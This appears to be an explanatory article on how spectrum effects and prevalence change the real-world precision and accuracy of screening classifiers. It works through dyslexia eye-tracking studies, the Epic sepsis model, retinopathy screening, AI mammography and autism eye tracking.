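A year later, the children silently read a page of ten short sentences while goggles recorded the position of both eyes 100 times a second. Recordings survived for 97 high-risk and 88 low-risk children, each lasting less than a minute. Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues calculated 168 measurements from each recording, such as the average length of fixations and forward jumps. They trained a support vector machine to separate the two groups and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times.

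The study avoided the most damaging kind of leakage by selecting measurements separately in each round of cross-validation, using only the training children. It used 48 measurements because that number gave the best cross-validated accuracy, but choosing the number this way probably made little difference. Classifiers that used 126 randomly picked measurements were 95.3% accurate, compared with 95.6% for the best one.

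The best classifier had a sensitivity of 95.5% (about 93 of the 97 high-risk children) and a specificity of 95.7% (about 84 of the 88 others). If both rates stayed the same in an ordinary school, its precision would be 54% at a prevalence of 5% and 71% at 10%, compared with 96% in the study.

Even these estimates are uncertain, because specificity was measured in only 88 children and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. At a prevalence of 5%, precision would be 31% if specificity were 89%, and 72% if it were 98%.

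The classifier also predicts a risk group, not a diagnosis. The project followed the children until age 29, and reading problems persisted in most of the high-risk group. But few Swedish children received a dyslexia diagnosis at the time, so nobody knows how many of the 97 would have qualified for one.

### The children in between

The precision of 54% assumes that the classifier would clear 95.7% of all children above the lowest 5%, but the study measured specificity only in children who read at an average level or better. If that means the upper half, the study left out the 45% of children between the lowest 5% and the median. As in other extreme-group designs, the people left out are the hardest to classify.

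Nobody has measured how the Swedish classifier treats them, so the figures below are illustrations. They cover 1,000 children, of whom 50 are in the lowest 5%, 450 are in between and 500 are average or better:

| | Same specificity for everyone | Specificity of 80% for children in between | Bell-curve model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, lowest 5% | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Flagged, in between | 19 | 90 | 207 |
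| Flagged, average or better | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Precision | 54% | 30% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 89% | 77% |

The middle column is based on the assumption that the classifier would wrongly flag one in five of the children in between. The last column uses a figure from a model in which reading ability and the classifier's score both follow bell curves, and the score gets steadily worse as reading does, with some random scatter. A correlation of about 0.81 between the two reproduces the study's sensitivity and specificity. With that correlation and the same cut-off, the classifier would flag 46% of the children in between.

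The classifier and the prevalence are the same in all three columns. A lower prevalence alone would have left the accuracy at 96%, so the falls to 89% and 77% are due entirely to children the study didn't test.

The bell-curve model may be too pessimistic, because the classifier would flag fewer of the children in between if severe reading problems change eye movements in a way that mild ones don't. But the children in between probably have eye movements in between, too, since the connection between eye movements and reading ability isn't limited to the weakest readers. Strandberg, Benfatto Nilsson and colleagues (2022), in *Eye movements during reading and their relationship to reading assessment outcomes*, found that Swedish elementary school children's eye movements predicted their results on several tests of word reading.

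### How the definition of dyslexia sets its prevalence

Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues see no natural boundary between dyslexia and ordinary poor reading, so the number of people with dyslexia depends on where the line is drawn. If reading scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff 1.64 standard deviations below the average includes 5% of children, a cutoff at 1.28 includes 10%, and a cutoff at 1 includes 16%. Vajs, Ković and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal Eye-Tracking Feature Set for Improved Recognition of Dyslexic Reading Patterns*, report that up to 20% of people have some of these difficulties, while about 7% have them badly enough for a diagnosis.

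Changing the definition of dyslexia changes who counts as a case as well as the prevalence. The 71% precision at a prevalence of 10% assumes that the classifier would detect the lowest 10% of readers as well as it detected the lowest 5%. In the illustration with 80% specificity, the classifier flags about 160 of the 1,000 children, however dyslexia is defined. Raising the cutoff from the lowest 5% of readers to the lowest 10% would add 50 cases, of whom the classifier flags 10. Its precision would then rise from 30% to only 36%, and its sensitivity would fall from 96% to 58%.

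The fall in sensitivity would be smaller in practice, because among children between the old and new cutoffs, those just above the old one are the most likely to be flagged. A classifier's sensitivity and specificity apply only to the definition of dyslexia the researchers used. Two studies of the same classifier can get different results because one counted the lowest 5% of readers as dyslexic and the other the lowest 10%.

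### Later eye-tracking studies

The review by Dutta and colleagues covers research up to March 2026 and includes 14 studies that built prediction models. Four of them used recordings of the same 185 Swedish children, and each had a best accuracy between 95.6% and 96.6%. These results can't independently confirm each other, and they may share a bias because researchers have tried so many methods on the same recordings.

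In the studies that collected their own data, cases were usually far more common than in any school:

| Study | Language | Cases and non-cases | Share of cases | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rello and Ballesteros | Spanish | 48 and 49 | 49% | Ten-fold cross-validation | 80% |
| Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues | Swedish | 97 and 88 | 52% | Ten-fold cross-validation | 96% |
| Raatikainen and colleagues | Finnish | 30 and 131 | 19% | Five-fold cross-validation | 90% |
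| Vajs and colleagues | Serbian | 15 and 15 | 50% | Leaving out one child at a time | 94% |
| Svaricek and colleagues | Czech | 13 and 22 | 37% | Five-fold cross-validation | 87% (balanced) |
| Svaricek and colleagues | Danish | 18 and 18 | 50% | Nine-fold cross-validation | 86% (balanced) |

In 2015, Rello and Ballesteros published what they believed was the first study to detect dyslexia from eye movements using machine learning. Their 97 participants, aged 11 to 54, each read 12 short texts in 12 typefaces. They kept all of a person's readings in the same cross-validation fold, which prevents the kind of leakage common in EEG studies.

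The 2021 Finnish study by Raatikainen and colleagues comes closest to testing a classifier on a sample that includes middling readers. It counted pupils in the lowest 10% for reading fluency as cases and apparently compared them with all the others in its sample. The classifier's accuracy was 90%, only 9 points higher than if it had labelled every pupil a non-case. The accuracy and the reported sensitivity of 85% imply a specificity of about 91%, close to the overall 88% in the milder illustration. At a prevalence of 10%, about 51% of the pupils it flagged would be cases. However, the sensitivity is based on only 30 pupils and varied widely between rounds of cross-validation.

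The Serbian study is some evidence against the illustrations. Vajs and colleagues chose their comparison children at random from three ordinary schools instead of picking good readers, and still reported 94%. But 15 children can include only a few weak readers, and the 94% was the best result from several algorithms and sets of measurements. *Accessible Dyslexia Detection with Real-Time Reading Feedback through Robust Interpretable Eye-Tracking Features* (Vajs, Papić and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same children, reached 89% with a single measurement.

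#### Czech children and Danish adults

Svaricek and colleagues drew each child's fixations as a picture, with an ellipse for every fixation and a lighter colour for longer ones. They adapted an image-recognition network, already trained on a million ordinary photographs, to classify the pictures. Each child read three texts, and the final classification was the majority result. The cases had a diagnosis of dyslexia and the comparison children had no symptoms of it, so this study also left out children who had symptoms but no diagnosis. Each round tested only 7 children, and accuracy varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 13 points.

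The researchers also report 86% on Danish readers as evidence that their method generalises. They trained new networks on the Danish data instead of applying the Czech ones, so this was not an external validation. They took 18 adults with dyslexia and 18 without from a collection of 57. Björnsdóttir, Hollenstein and Barrett (2023), in *Dyslexia Prediction from Natural Reading of Danish Texts*, had recorded the readers with dyslexia separately, following the design of an earlier collection of typical readers. Any difference between the two rounds of recording could have helped a classifier tell the groups apart.

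EyeBench's *Dyslexia Detection (CopCo)* compares many models on the Danish collection and shows how much depends on who and what is new in the test:

| | Best model's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| New texts, familiar readers | 81.5% |
| New readers, familiar texts | 77.7% |
| New readers and new texts | 65.6% |

The model that did best on familiar readers, a random forest, fell from 81.5% to 69.8% on new ones, so part of its success probably came from recognising individuals. Prevalence can't explain any of these differences. The 86% isn't strictly comparable with the benchmark, because Svaricek and colleagues used selected readers and combined the predictions from five paragraphs of a text that every participant had read.

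Vajs and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained on one collection of eye movements and tested on another. It was 85.6% accurate on one collection and 82.9% on the other. Testing on a separate collection is a stronger test than cross-validation, but if both collections included only clear cases and clear non-cases, it couldn't reveal errors on the children in between.

#### A study with a middle group

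Shalileh and colleagues included a middle group. They recorded the eye movements of 307 Russian pupils and divided them by reading speed into 213 typical readers, 72 with dyslexia (more than 1.5 standard deviations below average) and 22 at risk (between 1 and 1.5 below). If reading speed follows a bell curve, a representative sample with 72 children with dyslexia would have had about 99 at risk instead of 22.

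The best models had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93, but the researchers weighted each group's score by its size, so the score for the 22 at-risk pupils made up only 7% of the weighting. A model that classified all 22 as typical readers and made no other mistakes would still score 0.89.

The best model's three most useful inputs were non-verbal intelligence, sex and age, so the eye movements weren't the main source of the result either. Age was informative partly because, in this sample, 28 of the 69 fourth-graders had dyslexia but none of the 20 sixth-graders did. A model can learn such a pattern and do well in cross-validation, but the pattern would be useless in another school.

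### Children with other difficulties

Classifiers also have to avoid flagging children who struggle at school for reasons other than dyslexia. In an earlier study, a French group compared 46 adolescents with dyslexia and 41 healthy ones. The classifier used how their eyes jumped between lights, without any reading, and had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82.5%.

El Hmimdi and Kapoula (2025), in *Distinguishing Dyslexia, Attention Deficit, and Learning Disorders*, then tried to separate children with dyslexia from children with attention deficits or general learning problems, using similar recordings from 20 European clinics. The model with the highest F1 score for dyslexia on the jumping task had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 36%, meaning it flagged 67% of the children with dyslexia and 64% of the others. A flag therefore gave a clinician almost no information about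 whether a child had dyslexia.

Balanced accuracy for dyslexia was between 50% and 55% for all five models on both eye-movement tasks, which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that machine learning could successfully identify dyslexia. On average, children with dyslexia differed significantly from those with general learning problems on 16 of 34 measurements, but individual children's measurements overlapped too much for a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

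The comparison with the earlier study isn't exact, because the clinics probably applied the labels less consistently than a single research team would, which would lower any classifier's scores. Still, a school contains children with attention deficits and general learning problems, and a study that compares dyslexic readers only with healthy readers leaves them out.

### Tests in ordinary schools

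As Dutta and colleagues describe them, none of the 14 prediction studies tested a finished classifier on all the pupils in ordinary school classes. *Screening for Reading Difficulties* (Gran Ekstrand, Nilsson Benfatto and Öqvist Seimyr, 2021) came nearest, comparing eye-tracking results with full neuropsychological assessments. Two of its three researchers had helped develop the Swedish classifier. According to Dutta and colleagues, the study covered eight children aged 9 and 10 whom the screening had marked as at risk. These children did read poorly, and some also had attention problems.

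A study of flagged children can estimate only precision, and eight children give a very rough estimate. Even if all eight had turned out to have dyslexia, the 95% confidence interval would run from 68% to 100%. Because the study included no cleared children, it couldn't estimate how many cases the screening misses.

The same research led to a company, Lexplore, which sells eye-tracking assessments to schools. Karolinska Institutet's *Tracking the risk for dyslexia in children* reports that Lexplore has screened some 40,000 children and identified about 10% as needing support from specialised teachers. These figures show that schools can use the method on a large scale, but not how many of the roughly 4,000 flagged children had dyslexia, or how many of the other 36,000 did.

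The 10% may also largely result from the scoring. According to *Preventive Digital Mental Health for Children in Primary Schools*, a study of whether schools find such tools acceptable, Lexplore places each child on one of five reading levels standardised for age and sex. If the company sets the lowest level to include a fixed share of children, that share would be much the same whatever the prevalence of dyslexia.

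Lexplore does not have to use the cut-off from the 2016 study, which would flag 28% of all children in the bell-curve model. With a stricter cut-off that flagged 10%, the model gives a sensitivity of about 72% for the lowest 5% of readers and a precision of about 36%. A teacher who gave extra reading lessons to all the flagged children might find this acceptable, since many of the false alarms would be weak readers who could use the help. But a flag would be a poor basis for telling parents that a child probably has dyslexia.

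Schools could also use cheaper equipment. Dutta and colleagues cite a Korean study in which 200 children read twice in front of a tablet's ordinary camera. Measurements from the two sessions agreed well, with reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. An accurate test needs repeatable measurements, but they don't guarantee accuracy, and at these reliabilities a child near the cut-off could easily be flagged on one day and not on another. In *Serious gaming and eye-tracking for the screening, monitoring, and diagnosis*, Shaikh, Higley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of games and eye tracking for children's developmental disorders. They found that most of the tools were hard to use on a large scale and that few studies followed the children for long.

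### A web game tested on thousands of people

A screening test that needs no special equipment can reach far more people. In *Predicting risk of dyslexia with an online gamified test*, Rello, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2020) built an online game in Spanish and trained a model to predict dyslexia from how people played it. Among more than 3,600 participants, the model detected over 80% of those with dyslexia. They then tested the method on over 1,300 new participants, who used tablets instead of desktop computers and played versions adapted to their age. Sensitivity was over 78% among those aged 12 or older.

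People with dyslexia were a minority in these data, and *NEUROCOG-DysNet* (2026) notes that other researchers have had to deal with this imbalance when reusing the data. A large sample with a minority of cases can estimate sensitivity much more precisely than a small balanced one. If a tenth of the 3,600 had dyslexia, a sensitivity of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 76–84%. With the 13 cases in the Czech study, the interval would be about 53–93%, so a fall from 80% to 78% could not be detected.

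The game's sensitivity also stayed almost the same with new people and a different device, which cross-validation cannot test. At 80%, it was still well below the Swedish classifier's 95.5%. The game data may contain less information about dyslexia than eye movements do, but part of the difference probably comes from how the Swedish study selected children.

The game's precision could still be low in the general population. If its specificity were also 80% and the prevalence of dyslexia were 10%, only 31% of the people it flagged would have dyslexia.

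The English version of the game provides some direct evidence about the people in between. *Screening Dyslexia for English* (Romero and Rello, 2025) analysed 267 players aged 7 to 60 and counted 27% as having dyslexia, including people who only suspected they had it. People without dyslexia who had failed language subjects at school played worse than people with dyslexia who hadn't. A classifier based on this game would tend to flag the first group and miss the second, and a study that compared only clear cases with good readers would include neither.

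Romero and Rello also trained classifiers on one age group and tested them on another. The table gives the balanced accuracy, with cross-validation where the training and test ages are the same:

| Trained on | Tested on ages 7–8 | Tested on ages 9–10 | Tested on ages 11 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 7–8 | 85% | 66% | 74% |
| Ages 9–10 | 85% | 70% | 84% |
| Ages 11 and over | 63% | 60% | 88% |

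The share of people with dyslexia ranged from 16% in the oldest group to 47% in those aged 9 and 10, but this can't explain the falls in balanced accuracy. Some of the variation must be due to chance, because the two younger groups had only 57 and 45 people. For example, the classifier trained on ages 9 and 10 oddly did better on both of the other groups than on its own.

The classifier trained on the oldest group had the most data, and its accuracy fell the most, from 88% to about 60% on children aged ten and under. At age seven, players with and without dyslexia all did poorly at the game, so their results give a classifier little information to tell them apart at the age when a screening test would be most useful.

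## Medical screening tools in use

Few dyslexia classifiers have been used outside research samples, but hospitals and national health services already run other classifiers on very large numbers of patients. For these tools, we can compare developers' reported results with the results in practice.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment can save the patient's life. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, also supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a cut-off the hospital has chosen. Epic developed the first version on records from three health systems and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

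In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUROC was only 0.63. With a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 other sepsis cases. Its accuracy was 80%, whereas a rule that flagged nobody would have reached 93%.

Another hospital system had much better results with an Epic sepsis score:

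| | Hospital system using diagnosis codes | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 11,512 | 38,455 |
| Cut-off | 5 | 6 |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 33% |
| Specificity | 81% | 83% |
| Precision | 34% | 12% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.63 |

If prevalence alone had differed, precision at Michigan would have been 24%. The rest of the gap in precision comes from the lower sensitivity. The cut-offs differ by one point, but that can't explain the gap in AUROC.

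A more likely explanation is that the two evaluations counted different things as success. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic's development data included every case that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US public health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

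Some of the Epic sepsis model's inputs, such as orders for antibiotics, reflect what doctors already suspect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients with a success rate of 87%. The rate fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. At another health system, the score reached the cut-off a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a common test when they suspect sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a median warning time of zero in two Houston emergency departments, with a sensitivity of 14.7%, specificity of 95.3% and precision of 7.6%.

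#### Nine hospitals with different amounts of sepsis

In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the first version's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for each hospital. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of stays) and 0.72 at the one where it was rarest (4.0%).

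The model therefore did worse where the disease was more common, unlike the dyslexia classifier, which did better. The correlation between prevalence and AUROC is −0.80 across the nine hospitals, but only −0.21 without the two that had the most sepsis.

Prevalence alone can't change an AUROC, so the patients must have differed in some other way. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Very ill patients often have abnormal blood tests and vital signs without sepsis, so they are harder to tell apart from patients who have it. The researchers suggest that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

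#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. They set the cut-off separately in each system so that the sensitivity was always 60%:

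| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

This version's AUROC roughly matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, so the new version is better. But its precision was still no higher than 26%, mostly because sepsis is uncommon.

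The differences in precision between the four systems, however, don't follow prevalence. Sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon as at MetroHealth. With Oregon's specificity, MetroHealth's precision would have been about 8%. It was 20% because only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis triggered an alert, compared with 12% in Oregon. Michigan and Emory had similar prevalences, yet Emory's precision was nearly twice as high. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections caught outside the hospital, which made up more of the cases at Emory and MetroHealth.

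The cut-offs needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37, so one hospital can't safely copy another's. The 60% figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. The model can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These were 10 to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the system. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity to between 42% and 54%.

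Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local retraining on 31,951 stays near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them, and a cut-off of 25 gave a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 88% and a precision of 14.5%. The results by age show how far a single cut-off can vary within one hospital network:

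| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| Precision | 23% | 16% | 14% |

Precision was highest in the youngest patients, although sepsis was only a tenth as common among them as among the oldest. If the model had kept the sensitivity and specificity it had in the oldest group, its precision in the youngest would have been about 1%. Older patients tend to have higher scores whether or not they have sepsis, so the same cut-off is stricter for younger patients. This raised precision in the youngest group, but the model missed about two-thirds of the patients there who had sepsis.

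The definition of sepsis also changes its measured prevalence. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, and prevalence ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. Under the definition with the lowest prevalence, the model had its highest AUROC (0.94) but an AUPRC of only 0.16. Under the definition with the highest prevalence, its AUROC was 0.89 and its AUPRC was 0.24.

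The AUROC of 0.89 also depends on which patients the researchers included. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, and only 0.3% of these people had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75. The overall AUROC was higher because it included the people who went home, most of whom were easy to classify.

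#### The cost of false alarms

During the 2018–2019 stays at Michigan, staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they had responded only to each patient's first alert. The model scores patients repeatedly, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues found that with the second version, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. When Tuttle and colleagues counted individual scores instead of patients, precision was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

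The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated by patient and 0.62 when calculated by score. Much of the gap comes from how researchers choose the score for each patient. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, which left out false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the entire stay. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

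Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC for individual scores fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, correct one.

Staff also stop responding to alerts. At one large health system they acknowledged only 13% in 2023, though *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this partly to workload. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but notes that even correct alerts can disrupt an understaffed ward. Patel and colleagues list unnecessary tests, antibiotics and transfers to intensive care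 among the possible harms of false alarms to patients.

### Diabetic retinopathy screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors can detect the damage in a photograph of the back of the eye, often before the patient notices any symptoms.

In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, trained on about 128,000 retinal photographs from the United States and India. They tested it on two other collections, in which 8% and 15% of the gradable photographs showed retinopathy serious enough to refer to a specialist. With a cut-off chosen for high specificity, sensitivity was 90% in the first collection and 87% in the second, and specificity was 98.1% and 98.5%. These rates imply a precision of about 80% and 91%. With a lower cut-off, sensitivity in the first collection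 was 97.5% and specificity 93.4%, which implies a precision of about 56%.

Thailand had a strong reason to try deep learning to screen for diabetic retinopathy. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that the country had 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the ophthalmologists practised in Bangkok, while most of the patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. A patient could therefore make a long journey because of a false alarm.

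Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used a deep-learning system during ordinary appointments in the national screening programme. It detected sight-threatening disease with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity. Retina specialists reviewing the same patients' photographs achieved 84.8% sensitivity and 95.5% specificity. The system's accuracy of 94.7% implies that roughly 17% of the patients in this comparison had sight-threatening disease, which gives a precision of about 80%.

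The system therefore kept most of its performance in a new country and in routine use. The comparison with the 2016 study is only approximate, because that study also counted milder disease. According to *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, the Thai study excluded people who already had a diagnosis of severe disease, people who had had laser treatment or surgery on the retina, and people whose eyes staff couldn't photograph. Excluding known severe cases makes sense in a screening study, because these people already need a specialist, but it lowers the prevalence and removes the cases that are easiest to detect.

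#### The second round of screening

Screening itself has the same effect. When a programme finds people with the disease and sends them for treatment, the next round contains fewer cases, and those that remain are either new or were missed before. Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, studied this with 5,738 Thai patients who had been screened twice, two years apart. Specialists established who really had sight-threatening disease. The researchers then removed from the second round everyone whom a given method had detected in the first:

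| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: prevalence | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| Classifier: sensitivity | 95% | 90% |
| Human graders: prevalence | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Human graders: sensitivity | 74% | 57% |

The photographs that remained were harder for both. With a specificity of 95% in both rounds, the classifier's precision would have fallen from 73% to 49%. Most of that fall comes from the lower prevalence, and the rest comes from lower sensitivity, caused by the change in the mix of cases. A programme that judged its classifier only by the first round would overestimate its performance in later rounds.

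#### Photographs that the system rejects

*From validation to public health impact* cites a review of 34 real-world studies that found a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89% "among gradable images". These figures exclude images that could not be graded. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that in Thailand the system rejected 8 to 39% of images because of their quality, and that poor lighting was among the practical problems.

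Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and the system rejects the photographs of a fifth of all patients, whom the clinic refers to a specialist to be safe. Among 1,000 patients, the system flags 75 of the 80 sick people with usable photographs and 79 of the 720 healthy ones. The clinic refers these 154 people, along with the 20 sick and 180 healthy people whose photographs the system rejected. The disease is present in 49% of the referred patients with usable photographs but in 27% of all referred patients, although neither the prevalence nor the classifier's accuracy has changed.

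Accuracy also depends on the choice of system. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on the same photographs from 202,886 screening visits in London (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*). Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from about 84% to 99%. Because all eight systems assessed the same people, the range must come from the systems and their cut-offs, not from prevalence or the mix of patients.

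### AI-supported mammography

Mammography has the largest difference in prevalence between early tests and ordinary screening. The Swedish MASAI trial used Transpara, a program that scores each mammogram for the risk of cancer and marks suspicious areas. In an early comparison with 101 radiologists, 653 of the 2,652 examinations (25%) showed cancer. The program's AUROC was 0.84, against an average of 0.81 for the radiologists. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1% of women are found to have cancer within two years.

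MASAI measured performance directly in that population. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the program sent the highest-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and the radiologists could see its marks. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the results after two years of follow-up in *The Lancet*:

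| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Precision | 30% | 26% |

With AI support, the program found more cancers and called back almost the same number of women without cancer (772, compared with 765 without AI). AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Even so, about 70% of the women called back did not have cancer.

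These figures are for radiologists working with a program, and the radiologists decided whom to call back, so the figures don't measure how the program would perform by itself. But they need no correction for prevalence, because the trial took place in the population where health services would use the tool.

### Eye tracking for autism

EarliPoint, a US device, shows toddlers short videos of social scenes and records where they look. A classifier compares each child's gaze with that of other children of the same age. In 2023 Warren Jones and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 90% in one group of 719 children, and a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82% in a second group of 370.

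They then tested the device in six specialist clinics, where experts assessed 475 children aged 16 to 30 months without seeing its results and found that 221 (47%) had autism. The sensitivity was 71% and the specificity 81%, which gives a precision of 76%. Prevalence can't explain the fall in both rates. The mix of children is a more likely cause, since children whom doctors refer to a specialist clinic often have other developmental problems that resemble autism.

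The cases the experts were sure about support this. In these 335 children, sensitivity was 78% and specificity was 85%. A study that left out the uncertain cases would have reported those higher figures.

The device's 76% precision can't be assumed to hold at ordinary check-ups. About 3% of US children have an autism diagnosis. At that prevalence, and with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the clinics, the device would flag about 21 of the 30 autistic children in every 1,000 and about 187 of the 970 others, a precision of 10%. Each false alarm would worry a family and take up a place at a clinic. Toddlers at an ordinary check-up are probably easier to classify than those at a specialist clinic, so the specificity might be higher, but the clinic study can't show by how much.

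The device's 2022 clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reflects this. It allows specialised developmental disabilities centres to use the device for children aged 16 to 30 months as an aid to a qualified clinician's diagnosis, but doesn't cover screening all toddlers. Prevalence in the study and in the permitted setting should therefore be similar.

### What reporting rules and regulators ask

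TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in 2024, covers what researchers should report about prediction models. The 2026 studies by Wong and by Dutta and McMurry both followed it. Researchers should report the number of people with the outcome in each analysis, which gives the prevalence, and any differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. If they rebalanced their training data, they must say so and explain whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. They must also explain how they chose any cut-off.

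STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends an older checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. The older checklist covers how researchers recruited participants, whether they set the cut-off in advance, how severe the disease was among the sick, and which other conditions the people without it had. The last two items matter most for the spectrum effect, and a report that gives only the prevalence leaves them out. STARD-AI adds items on the datasets, the algorithm and its fairness to different groups.

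Checklists improve reports, but regulators have more influence over whether a study's sample is suitable because they decide what a company may claim. The FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic studies recommends testing people who represent the population in which doctors will use the test. It also advises against discarding equivocal results when calculating sensitivity and specificity. Similarly, leaving out photographs too poor to grade can make a screening system look better than it is.

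In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on devices that contain AI, recommending that companies show that their data represent the intended patients and report performance in relevant subgroups. The sepsis results by age show why an overall figure isn't enough. FDA guidance isn't binding, so a company can make its case in another way.

### People who test negative

Once a tool is in use, doctors usually examine only the people it flags. This is enough to measure precision but not sensitivity. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 people and 400 of them turn out to have the disease. Its precision is 40%. What the hospital can't see is how many of the 9,000 cleared people are sick:

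| Sick people among the 9,000 cleared | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 80% | 94% | 40% |
| 400 | 8% | 50% | 93% | 40% |

The hospital's records look the same either way. A tool could miss half of all cases for years without anyone noticing, and the hospital would also underestimate prevalence, because it would count only the cases it had found.

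The sepsis studies have a less obvious version of this problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors missed a patient's sepsis, the study counted that patient as a correct negative. Suppose 400 patients have sepsis but only 320 get a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags 192 of those 320 and 16 of the other 80, the study would report a sensitivity of 60%, but the true figure would be 52%.

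An alert can also lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis because of those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although the rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched to the new version. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing its scores to staff.

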